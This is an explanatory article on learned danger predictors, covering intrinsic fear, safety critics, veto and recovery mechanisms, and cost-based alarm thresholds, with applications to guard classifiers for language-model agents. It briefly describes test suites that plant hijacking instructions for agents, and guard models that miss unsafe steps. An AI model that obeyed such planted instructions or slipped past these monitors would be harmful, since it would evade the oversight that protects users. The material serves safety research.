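# Learned danger predictors for AI agents: false alarms, short horizons and changing policies

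## What is a danger predictor, and how can it act on an agent?

A danger predictor is a trained model that estimates whether an agent's current situation, or the action it is about to take, will soon lead to a catastrophe. Engineers first built such models for industrial plants and robots, where a wrong move can break machinery. Since about 2025, they have also applied danger predictors to language-model agents, which use a large language model to run commands, browse the web and edit files for a user. The predictor produces a score or a verdict, and another mechanism uses it to change what the agent does.

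### A robot near a ledge

Suppose a robot carries parcels across a loading dock that ends in a drop. The robot is an agent, a system that chooses actions in steps, here ten times a second. At each step it is in some state (its position, speed, heading and load) and picks an action, such as accelerating, braking or turning. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. In reinforcement learning, which trains agents by trial and error, the designers assign a number called the reward to the result of each action, such as 1 for every delivered parcel. Training then adjusts the policy to maximize the total reward.

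Later rewards usually count for less. *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) gives the standard sum of rewards as r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.99, a parcel that arrives a hundred steps from now is worth about 37% as much as one that arrives immediately, and if γ is 0.9, it is worth almost nothing.

Falling off the dock is a catastrophe, an outcome that the designers have labelled as never acceptable. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference between a bad outcome and a catastrophe with a car that is learning to drive. Going too slowly is tolerable for a while, but hitting a pedestrian is unacceptable even in the first minute of training.

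A danger state is a state from which the agent could reach a catastrophe within a small, fixed number of steps. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018) point out in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* that this idea depends on the physical world changing slowly. A parked car cannot be underwater one second later. If any state could follow any other, every state would be a danger state. For a robot rolling towards an edge at one metre a second, with steps of a tenth of a second, a limit of twenty steps makes the last two metres dangerous. The point of no return, the last moment at which some action could still prevent the fall, is within those two metres. If the robot needs half a metre to stop, that point is half a metre from the edge.

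The strip shows where a fall is possible, whereas a predictor usually estimates how likely one is, and that depends on who is driving. A robot with steady steering can run along the edge all day. The prediction horizon is the number of steps ahead that the score covers, and it can be a hard cut-off ("a fall within twenty steps") or a gradual fading. Safety critics have the fading kind. These are danger predictors that engineers train step by step to estimate the discounted probability of future catastrophe under a given policy. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, use this recursion:

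Q(s, a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) · γ · E[Q(s′, a′)]

Here I(s) is 1 if state s is a catastrophe and 0 otherwise, s′ is the next state, a′ is the action the policy would choose there, and E is the average over possible outcomes. Each action's score therefore depends on the score one step later, and so on. With γ = 0.9, a fall that is certain to happen in ten steps scores 0.35, while one fifty steps away scores 0.005, which is hard to tell from no danger.

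The predictor raises an alarm when the score is above a threshold. A false positive, or false alarm, is a safe state or action that the predictor flags, and the false positive rate is the share of safe cases it flags. A false negative, or miss, is a dangerous state or action that it does not flag, and the false negative rate is the share of dangerous cases it misses. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct.

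Describing a predictor takes at least two of these numbers. *ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on 1,220 logged steps, 352 of them unsafe, from AgentDojo, a test suite that plants instructions meant to hijack a language-model agent. OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-4o caught every unsafe step, but its overall accuracy implies that it also flagged about 540 of the 868 safe ones, a false positive rate of 62% and a precision of 39%. Qwen3Guard, a model built to moderate chat, caught about 6 of the 352 unsafe steps and hardly ever flagged anything. Its overall accuracy was still higher than GPT-4o's, at 71% against 56%, even though it is close to useless as a safeguard.

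### Why designers train a predictor instead of writing rules

A simple rule, such as braking near the edge, would be enough for the ledge, but most hazards have no such clear boundary. Saunders and colleagues note that hand-written checks do not scale to complex settings where accidents are diverse. Srinivasan and colleagues add that recognising a failure is much easier than describing what leads to it. Anyone can see that a robot has fallen over or dropped an object, but it is much harder to list in advance every combination of posture, speed and surface that ends in a fall. Constraints that engineers tune for one robot also may not work for the next.

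In the gas turbine simulation in *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues, 2008), a state can look safe when damage is already unavoidable. The turbine earns more reward as it burns more fuel, but burning also produces a humming in the combustion chamber that can damage the machine. At high output, each step multiplies the humming by twice the fuel setting, which runs from 0 to 1, and the controller can cut fuel by only 0.05 a step. At a fuel setting of 0.9 and a humming level of 1, the reward is about 3.2, nearly three times what the best policy earns on average, but by the simulation's equations the controller can no longer prevent damage. Even if it cuts fuel by the full 0.05 at every step, the humming climbs to about 8.9, and the reward crosses the damage limit on the sixth step.

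Hans and colleagues call such states supercritical. Someone with the equations can compute where supercritical states begin, but for a real plant the equations aren't available. Hans and colleagues therefore conclude that a safety function "can hardly be specified in advance" and has to come from data.

Letting the agent learn from its own mistakes does not solve the problem either. Saunders and colleagues argue that an agent learning purely by trial and error, with no prior knowledge and no model of its environment, avoids a catastrophic action only after trying it or a similar one. Even after a heavy penalty, a neural network can later forget what it learned and repeat the action.

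A trained predictor still needs examples of harm, but designers can choose where those examples come from. Srinivasan and colleagues list simulation, slow-moving robots, training under human supervision, and records of past accidents. A human overseer who stops each dangerous action in time can supply labels without any accidents, but this takes many hours of watching.

### Penalty, veto and replacement

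The mildest way to use a predictor is as a penalty during training. The training procedure multiplies the danger score by a weight and subtracts the result from the reward, as in Lipton and colleagues' method, intrinsic fear. If a shortcut along the ledge earns the robot a reward of 1, a danger score of 0.3 and a weight of 5 reduce its value to −0.5, so the robot learns to take another route.

One false alarm of this kind has little effect, because a single training update pushes the policy only slightly away from a safe place. But if the predictor makes the same mistake every time the robot passes, the robot learns to avoid a safe aisle. This loss is easy to overlook because logs don't record actions the agent never attempts. If the predictor misses a danger, the dangerous step looks as attractive as before, so the agent takes it and may keep taking it. Even a correct alarm only makes the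 action less likely on later occasions, so it can't prevent a catastrophe the first time the agent takes that action.

A veto stops a flagged action before it is executed. Srinivasan and colleagues set the probability of every action whose predicted danger is above the threshold to zero and let the policy choose among the rest. For language-model agents, the predictor is usually another language model. In *StepGuard* (2026), a typical example, the guard model reads the user's request, the descriptions of the available tools, the history so far and the candidate action, and returns a verdict of safe or unsafe. *StepGuard* treats the presence of a risk separately from that verdict. An agent that reads a malicious instruction on a web page and ignores it has met a risk but behaved safely, so flagging it would be a false alarm.

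The harm a false alarm does under a veto depends on what happens after the action is blocked. LlamaFirewall, a guardrail system from 2025, aborts the agent's whole workflow, so one false alarm can end the entire task. *OSGuard* (2026), which guards agents that operate a computer's interface, sends back a short explanation, and the agent proposes a different action from the same state. A false alarm then usually means one more attempt. The same is true of the coding agent Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. A retry helps only if an acceptable alternative exists. Mou and colleagues found that their own feedback-based guard cut harmful tool calls by 65% on average, while agents under attack from planted instructions completed about 10% more of their legitimate tasks.

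When a predictor that can veto actions misses a dangerous one, the action goes through in full. If that action deletes a database with no backup, blocking the next one will not bring the data back.

Blocking a dangerous action may not be enough to keep a moving machine safe. If a robot is already rolling towards an edge, blocking "accelerate" won't stop it, so the system also has to choose "brake". Replacement methods substitute another action for the blocked one. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) trains a task policy to pursue the reward and a recovery policy solely to reduce risk. The recovery policy acts whenever the predicted risk of the task policy's proposed action exceeds the threshold. The paper's motivating example is a robot learning to take a carton of milk out of a fridge. If the carton tips over, a person has to wipe up and reset the scene before the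 robot can continue learning.

Here a false alarm takes control from an agent that was doing fine. The recovery policy may undo several steps of progress, and if its manoeuvre is risky, such as braking hard with a tall load, the false alarm can cause an accident that the agent would have avoided. A miss leaves the task policy in control until the accident. An alarm after the point of no return amounts to a miss, because the recovery policy takes over a robot it can no longer stop.

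The quality of the backup controller also affects the predictor. The safety function used by Hans and colleagues estimates the worst reward that would follow if the backup controller took over after an action, so a worse controller makes more actions look dangerous. When they gave their turbine a backup controller learned from only 324 recorded transitions, the safety function rejected actions unnecessarily early, and the agent explored less of the safe region than it did with a controller they had specified by hand.

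Designers can combine the three mechanisms. For example, the human-trained blocker built by Saunders and colleagues stops an action, substitutes a safe one and penalises the agent for proposing the original action.

### From turbines to language-model agents

In 2008, Hans and colleagues paired a learned safety function with a backup controller. Intrinsic fear, introduced in 2016, put the danger score into the training objective, and the blockers of 2017 learned from a person's decisions about what to stop. Safety critics followed in 2020, in work by Srinivasan and colleagues, Thananjeyan and colleagues, and *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020). This last paper proved a bound on the probability of failure but still recorded failures with the threshold at zero, mainly because the critic's neural network was inaccurate early in training. The classifiers that now gate language-model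 agents also developed from chat moderation, where systems such as Llama Guard judged prompts and replies. In 2025, LlamaFirewall, ShieldAgent and Safiron extended the checking to an agent's reasoning, actions and plans, and the guards of 2026 judge each tool call before it runs. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on several of the company's paid plans have used such a classifier by default since August 2026.

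Danger predictors of all these designs fail in three main ways. First, they can be overcautious, blocking actions that were safe or that the agent needed to take to stay safe. Second, they miss damage that comes after their prediction horizon. A predictor with a five-step horizon would not flag the turbine at a fuel setting of 0.9, since the damage comes on the sixth step. Third, they become less accurate as the agent's policy changes. Suppose engineers train the ledge predictor while the robot moves at one metre a second, and the robot later learns to travel at three. With the same brakes, it now needs four and a half metres to stop instead of half a metre, and the predictor's training data contains no examples of that.

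## What happens when an agent is trained to avoid predicted danger?

An agent that loses reward whenever it enters a flagged state learns to avoid flagged states, whether or not the flags are right. The clearest example is intrinsic fear, a penalty method from Lipton and colleagues that uses a separate danger predictor. They designed it to stop neural-network agents from repeatedly returning to catastrophes they had already learned to avoid, which is a narrower purpose than general safety.

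### Why agents forget catastrophes

Lipton and colleagues worked with deep Q-networks (DQNs), agents that use a network to estimate Q(s, a), the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as it can afterwards. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate. Training moves each estimate towards the target r + max Q(s′, a′), the reward just received plus the best estimate available in the next state. The training procedure draws its examples at random from a replay buffer, a store of past steps.

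Once the agent avoids a catastrophe, it collects no new examples of it. The old examples drop out of the replay buffer if it holds only recent steps, or shrink to a negligible share of the samples if it holds everything. In both cases the network's weights keep changing to fit other states, so its estimates for the dangerous states can drift. A table of values would not have this problem, because each state has its own entry. A very large penalty for the catastrophe doesn't solve the problem, since the penalty disappears from training along with the steps that recorded it.

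Lipton and colleagues designed a small game, Adventure Seeker, to show the effect. The player stands on a hill that rises to the right, at a position s between 0 and 1, and starts each episode between 0.25 and 0.75. Every turn, the player moves 0.01 to the left or right, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, and earns a reward equal to s. A player who goes past either end falls off, which counts as the catastrophe and ends the episode. The solution is to move right when s is below a certain threshold and left when it is above. A DQN quickly finds a good policy, but with further training it starts moving right everywhere, and the player falls again.

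More recent experiments support this account of forgetting. In *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues (2026) trained three kinds of agent to park a simulated car, first in perpendicular bays and then at three other angles, with 500,000 steps on each. PPO, which discards its data after every update, lost its skill at perpendicular parking soon after the first switch. So did Drama, which trains a PPO agent inside a learned model of the environment. SAC stores the last million steps in a replay buffer, and its performance held until about step 1.25 million, when half of the perpendicular data had dropped out of the buffer. The researchers changed the task here, whereas in Adventure Seeker the data change because the agent succeeds.

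Training methods that limit harm can make forgetting worse. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026), agents trained with three standard safe-learning methods caused less harm than those trained with ordinary PPO but forgot more than those trained with methods designed for changing tasks.

### Intrinsic fear, step by step

Intrinsic fear adds a second network, the fear model F. It has the same structure as the DQN except for its single output, the estimated probability that a state will lead to a catastrophe within k steps. The number k is called the fear radius.

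The fear model has two buffers of its own. Suppose the radius is 5 and the player falls on turn 60. The last five states before the fall go into the danger buffer, and the first 55 go into the safe buffer. If an episode ends in catastrophe in fewer than five turns, all its states go into the danger buffer. While an episode is still running, a state enters the safe buffer once five more turns have passed without a catastrophe.

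After every turn, the training procedure draws a batch with half its examples from each buffer, labels the danger states 1 and the safe states 0, and updates the fear model F. Far fewer than half of the states the agent meets are dangerous, so the balanced batches push F's scores up. They also ensure that danger states always make up half of F's training examples, however rarely the agent now meets them. The danger buffer never discards anything, which is practical because catastrophes are infrequent.

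The score then enters the DQN's target:

r + max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′)

The fear factor λ scales the penalty. Suppose the player earns a reward of 0.9, the highest estimated value in the next state is 20, and the fear model gives that state a score of 0.1. With λ = 40, the penalty is 4, so the target falls from 20.9 to 16.9. If the next state ends the episode, the target is the reward minus λ.

Lipton and colleagues phase in the penalty by raising λ linearly from 0 to its final value. If the phase-in lasts 1,000 steps and the final value is 40, λ is 10 after 250 steps. They found that this made training more stable. A likely reason is that a new fear model's scores are close to random, so a strong penalty based on them would steer the agent arbitrarily.

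The definition of a danger state depends on what could follow, but the labels record which states the agent passed through shortly before a catastrophe. The position 0.97 goes into the safe buffer if the player then walks left, but into the danger buffer if the player walks right and falls. F therefore learns partly about the hill and partly about how the agent used to behave on it.

Lipton and colleagues tried the simpler remedy of training a DQN on past catastrophes more often, but it did no better than an ordinary DQN. They concluded that the wider danger zone matters, since it moves the penalty to states where the agent still has time to turn back.

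Current work on robots still uses much of this design. Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, trained a predictor for a simulated four-legged robot with labels for whether the robot fails within a set number of steps. They used separate safe and unsafe buffers, with a fixed ratio between them in every batch. They too did this to prevent forgetting. Failures become rare as the robot improves, and without the unsafe buffer the predictor would forget how the robot used to fall. They refined the design by giving a state ten steps before a failure less weight in training than a state one step before it, because its link to the failure is less certain.

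### What the penalty can cost

Subtracting a penalty changes what the agent is trying to maximize, so it could make the agent worse at its task. Theorem 1 in Lipton and colleagues' paper limits this loss. Let π* be the best policy for the original task, and let π̃ be the best policy once the penalty applies. Write η(π) for the average reward of a policy, without the penalty. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and π* spends at most a fraction ε of its time in the danger zone, then

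η(π̃) ≥ η(π*) − λε

The loss in average reward is at most λε. Under the penalty, π* loses at most λ on a fraction ε of its steps, so it scores at least η(π*) − λε. By definition, π̃ scores at least as well as π* under the penalty. Removing the penalty cannot lower π̃'s score, so its real average reward is also at least η(π*) − λε. If some optimal policy never enters the danger zone, ε is 0 and the penalty causes no loss in average reward.

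The bound is useful only when λε is small. In Adventure Seeker, λ is 40, so λε reaches 1 when ε is 0.025. Average rewards between 0 and 1 can't differ by more than 1, so the bound is uninformative from that point on. An ε of 0.025 is one turn in forty, which isn't much in a game that rewards the player for standing near the edge. With a radius of five moves of 0.01 each, the danger zone covers roughly the top 0.05 of the hill. The actual loss in this game is still small, because a player who settles at 0.9, well outside the zone, receives about 0.9 a turn.

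In other environments, the penalty can reduce the reward the agent earns. Suppose the robot on the loading dock has two routes. The narrow one, along the edge, earns an average of 0.8 per step as long as the robot doesn't fall, but 30% of its steps are in flagged states. The detour earns 0.6 per step and never enters a flagged state. If the fear model scores flagged states 1 and all others 0, the narrow route is worth 0.8 − 0.3λ under the penalty. At λ = 0.5 that is 0.65, so the robot stays on the narrow route. At λ = 1 it is 0.5, so the robot takes the detour. The robot switches routes at a λ of about 0.67, where the 0.3λ penalty equals the 0.2 difference in reward.

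At that point the theorem bounds the loss at 0.67 × 0.3, or 0.2, which is exactly what the robot loses, so the bound can't be tightened without further assumptions. At λ = 40 the bound is 12, although the robot still loses only 0.2.

Whether the detour is a mistake depends on whether the flags are correct. If the edge has a solid guard rail that the predictor has never learned to recognize, the robot is overcautious and gives up a quarter of its reward for no benefit. If one trip in a thousand along the edge ends in a fall, the detour is prudent, since a fall is a catastrophe. The robot behaves identically and earns 0.6 in both cases, so the designers can't tell from its reward log which case they are in.

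The size of the fear scores affects the robot's route as much as λ does. If the fear model gave the flagged states 0.5 instead of 1, the robot would not switch routes until λ reached 1.33. A designer who tunes λ for one fear model may therefore get a different route after retraining the model.

Srinivasan and colleagues tested a similar choice in simulation. Their method uses a safety critic both to veto risky actions and to penalize predicted risk when the policy is trained on a new task. Their agent could cross a narrow bridge between two lava pits or walk around both, while random noise disturbed its movements. Across repeated trials, it consistently took the bridge when they allowed a predicted failure risk of up to 0.2 and walked around when they lowered the limit to 0.05.

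Penalties can also stop an agent from doing its task at all. In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025) trained a DQN to cross a small grid-world island without stepping into the water, which brought a penalty and ended the episode. After early failures, the agent's estimates of future reward fell to about the same low level everywhere, and it moved back and forth between two or three squares near the start until time ran out. The agent learned to reach the goal when its input also included each square's distance to the nearest water. This experiment used a penalty for failure, without a danger predictor, but it suggests that overcaution can come from too little information about where the danger is, and that an accurate predictor could reduce it.

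In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, Sanchez (2025) gave an agent a fear-like penalty that activated above a threshold. Changing the threshold produced a range of avoidance behaviours that Sanchez compares to anxiety disorders.

### How large the penalty has to be

Too small a penalty leaves the dangerous route attractive. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) works out how large it must be when an unsafe action leads to disaster within H steps. In its setup, an agent that reaches an unsafe state stays there forever and receives −C at every step. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1. At best, an unsafe action brings a reward of 1 for H steps, followed by −C forever. At worst, a safe action brings 0 forever. With a discount factor γ, the safe action is certain to be better if

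C > 1/γᴴ − 1

With γ = 0.99 and a disaster five steps away, C has to exceed only about 0.05. If the disaster is a hundred steps away, C has to exceed 1.7, more than thirty times as much, because discounting shrinks the distant penalty. Intrinsic fear partly avoids this problem by penalizing the agent as soon as it enters the danger zone, before the disaster happens.

If the penalty for a catastrophe is too small, causing one can be the agent's best option. *ROSARL* (2023) looks for the smallest penalty that makes the optimal policy safe. In a small example from the paper, the agent still heads straight for the unsafe state when the penalty is 1, and the safe route becomes better only when the penalty is above 2. When every step has a negative reward, an agent may get a higher total reward by ending the episode in failure, so the penalty has to be larger than what the agent gains by avoiding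 the remaining steps. The penalty needed therefore depends on the size of the environment.

Designers usually choose the size of the penalty by trial and error. Thananjeyan and colleagues tested a baseline that subtracts a fixed penalty at each violation and found that the best penalty ranged from 20 to 3,000 across six simulated tasks. Differences in reward scale explain some of that range, but the best penalties for two navigation tasks with the same reward rule were still 1,000 and 3,000.

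### What Theorem 2 promises about a flawed classifier

A trained fear model makes mistakes, and Theorem 2 concerns their cost. It compares an agent that uses a learned fear model with one that uses a perfect fear model. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average loss is at most a constant times

λ · (1 − γ)/(1 − γₚ) · (V + log(1/δ))/N + (γ − γₚ)/(1 − γₚ)

N is the number of labelled states. V is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the classifier is. γₚ is the discount factor the agent uses for planning, which may be smaller than the true γ. If γₚ equals γ, the second term is zero and the bound on the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/N.

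A smaller γₚ limits how far an error in the fear score spreads through the agent's estimates, but it also makes the agent short-sighted. When γ = 0.99, lowering γₚ from 0.99 to 0.9 cuts the error term to a tenth but raises the term for short-sightedness from 0 to 0.9. This is worthwhile only if the fear model is very inaccurate.

The guarantee requires enough data, which can be a lot. The proof bounds the classifier's error rate by 3,200 × (V + log(1/δ))/N, where V is the classifier's VC dimension, N is the number of labelled states and 1 − δ is the confidence level. With a VC dimension of 1,000, which is modest for a neural network, guaranteeing an error rate below 1% with 95% confidence would take about 320 million labelled states. Networks often do much better than such bounds suggest, but trusting them to do so requires evidence beyond the theorem.

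The analysis also rests on assumptions that intrinsic fear does not meet. The learned model must make the fewest errors on the training sample of any model in its class, which ordinary neural-network training can't guarantee. The rate of 1/N requires that some model in the class makes no errors, which is impossible if the same state sometimes leads to a catastrophe and sometimes doesn't. The labelled states must also come from the same distribution as the states the final agent visits, but the buffers hold an artificial half-and-half mixture of states from earlier versions of the agent. An appendix adds an error term for a policy that keeps changing.

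Neither theorem limits the number of catastrophes. Theorem 1 bounds lost reward, and Theorem 2 bounds the loss relative to an agent with a perfect fear model, which may itself be overcautious.

### The original experiments

Lipton and colleagues compared DQNs with and without intrinsic fear. For the hill game, they used a network with one hidden layer of 128 units. In the three Atari games, they counted every lost life as a catastrophe.

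| Game | Fear radius | λ | Result compared with the plain DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adventure Seeker | 5 | 40 | No more falls after at most 14 runs; the plain DQN kept falling |
| Seaquest | 5 | 0.5 | Higher reward, similar catastrophe rate |
| Asteroids | 5 | 0.5 | Higher reward, fewer catastrophes |
| Freeway | 5 | 0.5 | Learned to score; the plain DQN scored nothing |

They also tested Cart-Pole, a pole-balancing task, where the method needed a wider radius of 20.

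The hill game is the best evidence that a separate memory of danger prevents forgetting, because it isolates the problem, although Lipton and colleagues built it for that purpose. The Atari results are harder to interpret. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the agent lost lives about as often as before but scored more points. Lipton and colleagues suggest that it may have learned to sacrifice lives for points. A penalty scaled by λ permits this, because an agent will still accept danger if the reward is high enough to outweigh the penalty.

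In Freeway, a chicken has to cross a road and earns points only when it reaches the other side. The plain DQN never scored within a few thousand episodes, while the agent with intrinsic fear improved rapidly. The gain was mainly in learning speed. Lipton and colleagues attribute it to the extra learning signal, but a chicken that never enters the road is never hit, so it isn't obvious why that signal should teach the chicken to cross.

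These experiments used small networks and an early type of agent, so they provide little evidence of how well a modern predictor would perform. The diagnosis of forgetting and the remedy, a separate store of dangerous examples, have lasted.

### Predicting danger one step at a time

A second way to train a predictor is as a safety critic, using the recursive equation from the first section instead of labels for a fixed number of steps.

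Start with the quantity the critic should estimate. Suppose that an episode ends at the first catastrophe, and recall that I(s) is 1 for a catastrophe and 0 for any other state. From state s, after action a, the discounted probability of catastrophe is the average of

I(s₀) + γI(s₁) + γ²I(s₂) + …

where s₀ is the current state and the agent follows its policy after the first action. At most one term in this sum can be non-zero, because the episode stops there. A catastrophe n steps away contributes γⁿ. If γ is 1, as Thananjeyan and colleagues note, the average is simply the probability that a catastrophe ever happens.

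There are two cases. If s is already a catastrophe, the sum is 1. If it isn't, the first term is 0, and every remaining term contains at least one factor of γ. Taking that factor out leaves the same kind of sum, starting from the next state s′ and the next action a′. Its average is Q(s′, a′), so the current score is γ times the average of Q(s′, a′). Putting the two cases together gives the recursive equation:

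Q(s, a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) · γ · E[Q(s′, a′)]

To train the critic, engineers take a recorded step, compute the right-hand side with a slightly older copy of the network, and reduce the squared difference between that value and the current estimate. Suppose a robot falls for the first time. With γ = 0.7, the fall has a value of 1, and the estimate for the step before it moves towards 0.7. After that estimate has risen, the estimate for the preceding step starts to move towards 0.49, and then the one before that towards 0.34. With fixed labels, all five states before the fall become positive examples at once. The critic needs more updates, but its scores rise gradually as the danger gets closer.

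The critic also has a limited horizon in practice, although its equation has no cut-off. With Srinivasan and colleagues' default discount of 0.7 and threshold of 0.1, a certain catastrophe scores 0.12 at six steps away and 0.08 at seven, so the critic can flag it at most six steps ahead. That is close to the five-step radius Lipton and colleagues used for most of their games. Thananjeyan and colleagues tuned their discounts to between 0.5 and 0.85. In their simulated maze, the discount was 0.5 and the threshold 0.15, so even a certain collision triggers an alarm at most two steps ahead. They avoided higher discounts because danger scores then spread so far from the obstacles that safe and unsafe states became hard to tell apart.

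A single score also mixes up how likely a catastrophe is with how soon it would happen. With γ = 0.7, a 50% chance of falling in two steps scores 0.245, and a 100% chance of falling in four steps scores 0.24. Mani and colleagues separate the two by training a network to predict a probability for each possible number of steps until failure. They give the agent this prediction as an extra input rather than as a penalty. In a task where a robot hand turns a pen, this reduced drops during training from about 6,700 to 4,800 for one standard algorithm and raised the agent's final reward by more than 70%.

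A critic learns from its own estimates, so its scores can be consistent with each other and still wrong. Suppose a robot moves safely back and forth between two states forever. If the discount γ is 1, the equation requires only that both states have the same score. The correct score is 0, but a critic that scores both states 1, meaning certain failure, would also have no error to correct. *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary bellman operator* (2024) gives this lack of a unique solution as one reason yes-or-no critics are hard to learn. A discount below 1 removes the false solution. If γ is 0.7, for example, each score must be 0.7 times the other, which is possible only if both are 0. But a lower discount also shortens the horizon. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* deliberately trains its critic to overestimate the probability of failure.

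Learned critics can still reduce harm. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026), a critic screened multi-step manoeuvres on a simulated map where an agent had to avoid a military zone and, at certain hours, a school. When the critic was learned during training, the agent committed 87% and 83% fewer total violations than under two methods with no such screen. With a critic trained in advance, it committed almost none.

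The two ways of training also treat old data differently. A fixed label records what happened after a state under whatever policy the agent had at the time. A critic is supposed to estimate what will happen under a particular policy, so data from older policies can bias its estimates. Srinivasan and colleagues explain that a cautious action can look dangerous if the data come from a reckless early policy that followed it with reckless actions. They therefore train their critic on a smaller buffer of recent behaviour, which in their experience gives better estimates. Discarding old failures brings back the risk of forgetting, which Lipton and colleagues try to prevent by keeping every danger state permanently. However, their predictor can then overestimate danger because of mistakes the agent no longer makes.

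## Where should the alarm threshold sit when catastrophes are rare?

The right threshold depends on how much worse a missed catastrophe is than a needless block. If a miss is a thousand times as bad, it makes sense to block an action that is 99.8% likely to be safe. The predictor then has to be accurate at very small probabilities, and most of its alarms will be false.

### The cost rule

Let p be the probability that an action leads to harm, L the cost of that harm, and c the cost of blocking a safe action. Allowing the action costs pL on average. Blocking it costs (1 − p)c on average, since the block is needless only if the action was safe. Blocking is therefore cheaper when pL > (1 − p)c, which rearranges to

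p > c/(c + L)

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived this threshold for classifiers in general. Suppose a needless stop makes the parcel robot miss one delivery, and a fall off the dock is as bad as missing 999. The robot should then stop whenever the risk of a fall is above 1 in 1,000.

The threshold is high when a miss is less serious than a false alarm. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) applies the rule to donor kidneys, using a model to decide whether each organ stays in the standard allocation sequence. The main results treat wrongly keeping a kidney in the sequence (a false positive) as twice as bad as wrongly taking it out (a miss), so a kidney stays in only if the predicted probability that it should is at least two-thirds. The paper also tests other ratios, up to a miss being nine times as bad as a false positive, which gives a threshold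 of 10%. For catastrophes, a miss can be thousands of times as bad as a false alarm.

The consequences of a mistake also vary from one action to the next. In an example from Elkan, a bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent card payment and loses $20 by refusing a legitimate one, which annoys the customer. Approving a legitimate payment earns 2% of its value, and approving a fraudulent one loses all of it. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $10 payment if fraud is more than 40% likely, but a $10,000 payment if fraud is more than about 2% likely. Deleting a scratch file and deleting a customer database likewise need different thresholds, even if the predictor gives both actions the same score.

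The simple rule assumes that a correct block does no harm. Elkan criticises a similar assumption in a well-known set of loan data, whose cost table lists a cost for turning away a good customer but none for turning away a bad one. The bank lends nothing in either case, so its cash flow is the same. Similarly, blocking an agent interrupts its task whether or not the action was dangerous. If every block causes a loss of c and a missed catastrophe causes a loss of L, the threshold rises from c/(c + L) to c/L. When L is 1,000 times c, this is a change from 1 in 1,001 to 1 in 1,000, so the simplification matters little when a catastrophe is far worse than a block.

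The rule's more important assumption is that a block always prevents the harm. If a block works only a fraction e of the time, the threshold is c/(c + eL). If it works half the time, the threshold roughly doubles. Once the harm can no longer be prevented, e is 0 and the threshold is 1, so no risk is high enough to justify a block.

### Accuracy at tiny probabilities

The rule also assumes that scores are calibrated, meaning that about 1% of the actions scored 1% lead to harm. When L is large, this is hard to achieve near the threshold. Suppose a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a needless block, so the threshold is about 0.01%. The system should block an action with a risk of 1 in 1,000 and allow one with a risk of 1 in 100,000. A predictor whose scores are off by one percentage point can't distinguish the two. Allowing the riskier action carries an expected loss of 10c, ten times the loss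 from a needless block.

Checking calibration at risks near 1 in 10,000 takes a lot of data. If engineers collect 10,000 independent actions that each carry that risk, there is a 37% chance that none leads to harm. To show with 95% confidence that the risk is below 1 in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 independent actions without harm.

Engineers can choose the threshold by testing candidates on examples instead of relying on probabilities. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) describes a procedure that tries each score as a threshold, adds up the costs of the resulting errors on a separate set of examples, and keeps the threshold with the lowest total. This works even if the scores are badly calibrated, as long as dangerous actions generally score higher than safe ones. Elkan recommends it for naive Bayes classifiers, simple models that give probabilities too close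 to 0 or 1 but tend to rank cases correctly.

The test set may contain only a handful of rare catastrophes. When L is 10,000 times c, catching one more catastrophe justifies up to 10,000 extra false alarms, so a single unusual accident in the data can greatly lower the threshold.

### Why balanced training data exaggerate danger

Many danger predictors are trained on data in which danger is far more common than it is when they are used. Intrinsic fear, for example, trains its network on batches that are half dangerous states and half safe ones. The network therefore learns to estimate the probability of danger as if half of all states were dangerous, and its scores are much too high in actual use.

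The correction is easiest to see with odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't. A probability of 0.9 is odds of 9. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a state is dangerous are the odds before looking at it, multiplied by how much more typical the state is of danger than of safety. In balanced training data the odds before looking are 1, so the odds in the score consist entirely of that second factor. In use, the odds before looking come from the base rate, the share of all cases that are dangerous. This gives

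true odds = score odds × base-rate odds

At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the base-rate odds are 1/999. A score of 0.9 then corresponds to true odds of 9/999, which is a probability of about 0.9%. The table gives the corrected probability for other scores and base rates.

| Score after balanced training | Base rate 1 in 100 | Base rate 1 in 1,000 | Base rate 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
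| 0.9 | 8.3% | 0.9% | 0.09% |
| 0.99 | 50% | 9% | 1% |
| 0.999 | 91% | 50% | 9% |

A high score can still justify a block. If a predictor is trained on balanced data and the base rate is 1 in 1,000, a score of 0.5 means a risk of 0.1%. That is the right threshold if a miss does 999 times as much harm as a needless block. Designers who raise the alarm at 0.5 on such a predictor have in effect chosen that ratio. Elkan proves a general formula for how many safe examples to keep in training so that a cut-off of 0.5 matches any desired threshold.

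Elkan advises training on the original data and then applying the cost rule to the predicted probabilities. Designers who balance their data to prevent forgetting can correct the scores after training.

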